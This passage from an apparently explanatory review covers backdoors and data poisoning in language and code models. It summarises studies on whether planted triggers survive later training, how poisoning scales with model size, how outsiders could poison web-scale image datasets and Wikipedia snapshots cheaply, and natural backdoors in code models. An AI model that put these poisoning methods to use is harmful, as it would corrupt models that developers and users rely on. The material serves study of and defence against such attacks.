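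The most plausible explanation is that the clean training worked against the backdoored behaviour in one study but not in the other. Both groups took their preference pairs from the same public collection, which favours harmless answers over harmful ones. Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor made models comply with openly harmful requests, which such data discourages. Hu and colleagues tested requests for ordinary computer tasks, so the data had little bearing on them. Earlier work that Souly and colleagues cite is consistent with this explanation. Pretraining backdoors that produced gibberish survived later training, but most of those that unlocked harmful answers did not.

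If this is right, preference training that teaches refusal would also do little against a backdoor that puts a flaw into otherwise ordinary code. Testing this prediction would require planting the same backdoor with the same amount of poison at different stages, then applying the same clean training. In image classifiers too, whether a backdoor survived later training depended on what that training changed.

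### Why larger models can be easier to backdoor

Hu and colleagues trained their three models on the same corpus with the same poison, so the poisoning rate and the number of poisoned examples were both fixed. The attack's success still rose steeply with model size. Carlini and Terzis had found a similar trend in their image models. A model with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor, one with 5 million learned it in some runs, and one with 30 million learned it every time.

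*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) tested this more broadly, with 24 open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters from eight families. Each model was fine-tuned on 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. Larger models learned significantly more of the unwanted behaviour from two of the three poisoned datasets, but neither contained a trigger. The third dataset taught a true backdoor, which made models write insecure web code. Larger models tended to learn more of this behaviour too, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

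In Google's Gemma-2 family, larger models were mostly less affected, the reverse of the general trend. Without Gemma-2, the trend for the code backdoor became significant as well. But excluding a family because its results look different is a poor basis for a general rule, so the evidence for code is suggestive at best.

Larger language models generally learn more from each example, which is Souly and colleagues' main explanation for why the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant. The larger models in their experiment also trained on more clean data, which may weaken the backdoor slightly, so the two effects may have cancelled out.

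When the output is long, a modest improvement in the probability of each token can produce a large improvement in the success rate. If the harmful command is 20 tokens long, single-sample success rates of 0.7%, 10.9% and 50.9% would correspond to average probabilities of 78%, 90% and 97% per token. Counting a prompt as a success after one hit in 32 samples raises the success rates further. The steep rise in Hu and colleagues' results could therefore come from a fairly steady improvement in how well the models learned the command.

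Hu and colleagues suggest instead that larger models are better at carrying a rare association through later training, but the larger models may simply have learned the backdoor better during pretraining. The measurements can't distinguish these explanations. The differences between model sizes were already present after supervised fine-tuning, and the tests before that stage are unreliable because the models hadn't yet been trained on the chat format.

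Success also did not always rise with model size. In additional runs, Hu and colleagues gave each model a corpus matched to its size, much as Souly and colleagues had done. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, at least one of 32 samples succeeded on 0.6% of prompts for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. The corpora were 15, 40 and 100 billion tokens, so dilution might explain the drop for the largest model. But each figure comes from one training run, and the results vary so much that the pattern may be due to chance.

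The same runs show that 250 documents are not enough for every backdoor. Hu and colleagues tried that number in five runs, covering all three model sizes and both types of trigger, and the finished agents never issued the harmful command. Souly and colleagues had tested for gibberish immediately after pretraining, where almost any nonsense counts as success, whereas Hu and colleagues' agents had to produce one specific command after three further stages of training. It is unclear from the five runs whether the 250 documents failed to plant the backdoor or later training removed it.

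## Evidence from real datasets and models in use

In every experiment so far, researchers put the poison into the training data themselves. A real attacker would first have to get it into data that somebody else will use. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured how easy that was for ten image datasets and for Wikipedia.

### How much an outsider could have changed

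Most large image datasets are lists of web addresses, each with a caption or a person's name, and whoever trains a model downloads the pictures later. By then an address may belong to someone else, who can put a different picture there. Carlini and colleagues estimated the share of each of ten datasets that an outsider could have controlled for $1,000. The table shows six of the ten, and the last column is that share multiplied by the size of the dataset.

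| Dataset | Released | Images listed | Share for $1,000 (at least) | Number of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces) | 2010 | 60,000 | 0.32% | 190 |
| FaceScrub (faces) | 2014 | 100,000 | 0.61% | 610 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.05% | 200,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 0.10% | 750,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.01% | 230,000 |

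An outsider could have controlled at least 0.01% of any of the ten datasets for less than $60 a year. In LAION-400M, 0.01% is about 41,000 images.

The newer datasets were probably more exposed to poisoning than the older ones. With $1,000, an attacker could have controlled far more images in them, and in Carlini and Terzis's experiments with captioned images, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share. Carlini and colleagues instead conclude that older datasets are easier to poison, because an attacker can control a larger share of them.

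People were still downloading all of these datasets. Carlini and colleagues monitored a few web addresses from each one and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They answered requests with an error message instead of a picture, so they did not alter anyone's training data.

An attacker of this kind can replace a picture but not its caption. To test whether that is enough to do damage, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the data, and trained a model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. A similar attack, also with 1,000 images, caused an explicit-content filter to flag the chosen picture more than 90% of the time. Neither attack used a trigger, so the results demonstrate targeted poisoning but are not direct evidence about backdoors.

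Wikipedia is exposed in a different way because developers train on periodic snapshots, which can preserve a malicious edit even if moderators soon undo it on the live site. Carlini and colleagues used 18 months of editing records to estimate that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of the articles in an English snapshot. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and 22 were higher than the English estimate. The researchers made no edits themselves, and they expect that bans and editing limits would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

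English Wikipedia made up 1.5% of the Pile, a text collection for training language models. If an attacker replaced every word in 6.5% of the articles, the poison would be about 0.1% of the Pile, the same rate that Hu and colleagues used in their main runs. In Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough, which is a tiny fraction of that amount.

The study did not cover code datasets. These come largely from public repositories, where anyone can publish, so their exposure to poisoning depends mostly on how developers select and filter files. An estimate for images or encyclopedia articles is little help in judging that exposure.

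### What the maintainers changed

After Carlini and colleagues warned them, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets published a cryptographic hash for each image. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all, so a downloader can discard any image that has changed since the maintainer recorded its hash. The researchers also added an optional hash check to the most popular download tool.

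Checking images against their original hashes discards a lot of data. Of the 3.3 million pictures in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. A strict check would throw away the other 1.8 million, presumably nearly all of them harmless, since websites often resize and re-encode pictures. Three newer datasets, released after the first version of the paper, did not include hashes.

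Carlini and colleagues proposed holding each Wikipedia snapshot back for a day and then applying the moderators' corrections. They estimated that allowing a day for corrections instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper does not report any change to the snapshots.

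A matching hash also proves only that a file has not changed since someone recorded the hash, so a picture poisoned before then will still match. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, likewise says that hashes, signatures and records of origin do not establish that a model behaves safely.

### Whether anyone has done it

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs of real attacks by searching for websites whose owner and images had both changed. They found one in CC-3M, which was serving advertisements, and none in LAION-400M. These results are only mildly reassuring, because about 183 million of LAION-400M's 408 million images had changed within nine months, and an attack could go unnoticed among so many ordinary changes. The search would also have missed anyone who poisoned a website they had owned all along.

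Some people now poison data openly. Artists can already use software to add disruptive data to their pictures to ward off AI models that copy their work. In January 2026, a project called Poison Fountain began asking website owners to feed faulty material to the programs that collect training data. Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that the material is computer code with logic errors and other bugs, which puts code models at obvious risk. But this poisoning is untargeted and has no trigger, and nobody knows how many websites have joined or whether AI companies filter the material out.

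A Reddit group with 46,000 followers spreads false claims for language models to pick up. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reports that the misinformation once led DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary can draw on web pages retrieved when the user asks a question, so the mistake doesn't show that the claim had entered any model's training data.

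### Malicious files are a different problem

Confirmed attacks on the AI supply chain are easy to find, but most of them involve ordinary malicious software. News reports often describe these attacks with the words "poisoned" and "backdoor" too:

- Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, describes two malicious releases of a Microsoft package for building AI agents. They stole passwords and access tokens as soon as Python started.
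- Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) analyses a fake add-on for a code editor. The "backdoor" in the title is a way to log in to the victim's computer remotely.
- *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) cites a 2024 report by the security company JFrog about malicious models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. There too, "backdoor" refers to access to the computer of the person who loads the file.

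The harmful part of these attacks is program code, so the model doesn't have to learn anything. A security scanner can look for the code, and an owner can delete it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) separates this threat from learned backdoors, which leave no malicious code to find.

Two other Microsoft publications come closer to learned backdoors in coding agents. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved versions of a model) can make a coding agent run an attacker's commands. Microsoft published the article as research, and its summary doesn't mention an attack on anyone, so it does not count as a confirmed incident.

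Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) demonstrates that editing fewer than ten neurons can plant a backdoor in a capable agent model, and that advanced AI agents can detect such edits. The attacker changes the weights directly, so the result is not evidence about data poisoning. Song (2026), in a Korean news report on the technique, writes that there were no known cases of real abuse.

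### Why the lack of reports means little

There seems to be no public, confirmed case of a deployed code model with a backdoor that an attacker planted through its training data. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. The agents that Hu and colleagues backdoored in 2026 existed only in their laboratory.

The absence of reported cases is stronger evidence against backdoors if someone would probably have found and reported one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that some deployed code model has a planted backdoor, and a 5% chance that, if it does, someone would have found and reported it by now. Hearing of no case then lowers the 10% only to 9.5%. If the chance of discovery and reporting were 90%, hearing of no case would lower it to 1.1%.

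The chance of discovering an attack is probably low. Users who never enter the trigger have nothing to report, and even a victim might not recognise an attack. For example, code models write insecure lines even without being poisoned, so a planted one looks like an ordinary mistake. Tracing it to poisoning would require the training data, which AI companies rarely publish. It would also require a way to tell a planted pattern from an ordinary feature, which is impossible in general without further assumptions.

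The lack of reported attacks may also mean that few have happened, because criminals prefer faster methods. A malicious software package starts stealing passwords the day someone installs it. Someone who poisons training data has to wait months for a model that may never be trained on that data, and can't easily check whether the attack worked. This explanation applies less to patient attackers such as intelligence services.

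### Backdoors that nobody planted

Models can also learn trigger-like reactions from clean data, as in the example of cows and grass. Researchers call these natural backdoors. Tao and colleagues found exploitable ones in normally trained vision models, according to *Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Chen and colleagues then looked for them in code models.

They fine-tuned CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder on clean data for four tasks: detecting defects, searching code, describing it in English, and repairing it. They also tested two somewhat larger models, StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder, on describing code, without fine-tuning them. For each of 12 target outputs, they searched for a variable or function name that would push a model towards that output on many different programs. This gave 44 combinations of model and target. The table shows average success rates.

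| Model | Detecting defects | Describing code | Repairing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 37.7% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| CodeT5 | 6.4% | 13.3% | 3.1% |
| UniXcoder | 68.1% | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| StarCoder, 1 billion parameters | – | 5.4% | – |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 1.3 billion parameters | – | 7.1% | – |

The high figures all come from defect detection, where the model only chooses between two labels. The classifiers were also only 60% to 66% accurate, so many of their decisions may have been easy to change. Low accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because CodeT5 was the least accurate of the three and by far the hardest to fool.

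Success rates were much lower when the models had to write something, even though a single changed word counted as a success, such as "close" in place of "open" in a description. None of the models wrote programs from scratch, so the study doesn't show how often a natural trigger would make a coding assistant insert a security flaw.

Chen and colleagues trace natural backdoors to imbalanced training data. For code search and description, every trigger they analysed in CodeBERT contained at least one word whose association with the target was more than three standard deviations above the average word's. Removing that word weakened the trigger much more than removing any other. Changing training settings, such as batch size or learning rate, made little difference.

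This evidence is good for search and description, but part of the behaviour it explains is reasonable. If a variable's name mentions files, the program probably involves files, and a search engine should rank it higher, but the model gives the name too much weight.

The explanation is weaker for defect detection. One trigger that made CodeBERT overlook a defect was a five-word name. One of the words never occurs in the dataset, and two others occur in fewer than ten of its roughly 27,000 programs. CodeBERT can hardly have learned much about those three words from the fine-tuning data, so the trigger looks more like an adversarial example than a shortcut in the data.

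Some natural triggers found in one model also work on others. Chen and colleagues trained a small model to imitate GPT-3.5's descriptions of code and searched the imitation for triggers. One of the triggers worked 12% of the time on GPT-3.5 itself, and two others failed.

Defences against planted backdoors gave inconsistent results. Activation clustering lowered the attack success rate on CodeBERT's defect detector from 37.7% to 23.6%, but raised it on CodeT5's from 6.4% to 11.9%. The modified loss of Yang, Zhou and colleagues raised it on both. This makes sense because these defences look for poisoned examples or try to stop a model from learning them, and the training data contained none. Training the model to ignore the triggers already found worked much better, lowering the success rate on defect detection to between 1.2% and 5.7%, but it doesn't protect against triggers that the search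 missed.

A defender who finds a trigger that works every time has reason to suspect that somebody planted it, but a weaker trigger could be planted or natural. In the same study, planted backdoors succeeded almost every time on defect detection, and they moved CodeBERT's internal representation of a program nearly three times as far as natural triggers did. The strongest natural trigger, in UniXcoder, still worked 73.8% of the time, more often than some of the deliberate attacks that Schuster and colleagues aimed at chosen repositories.
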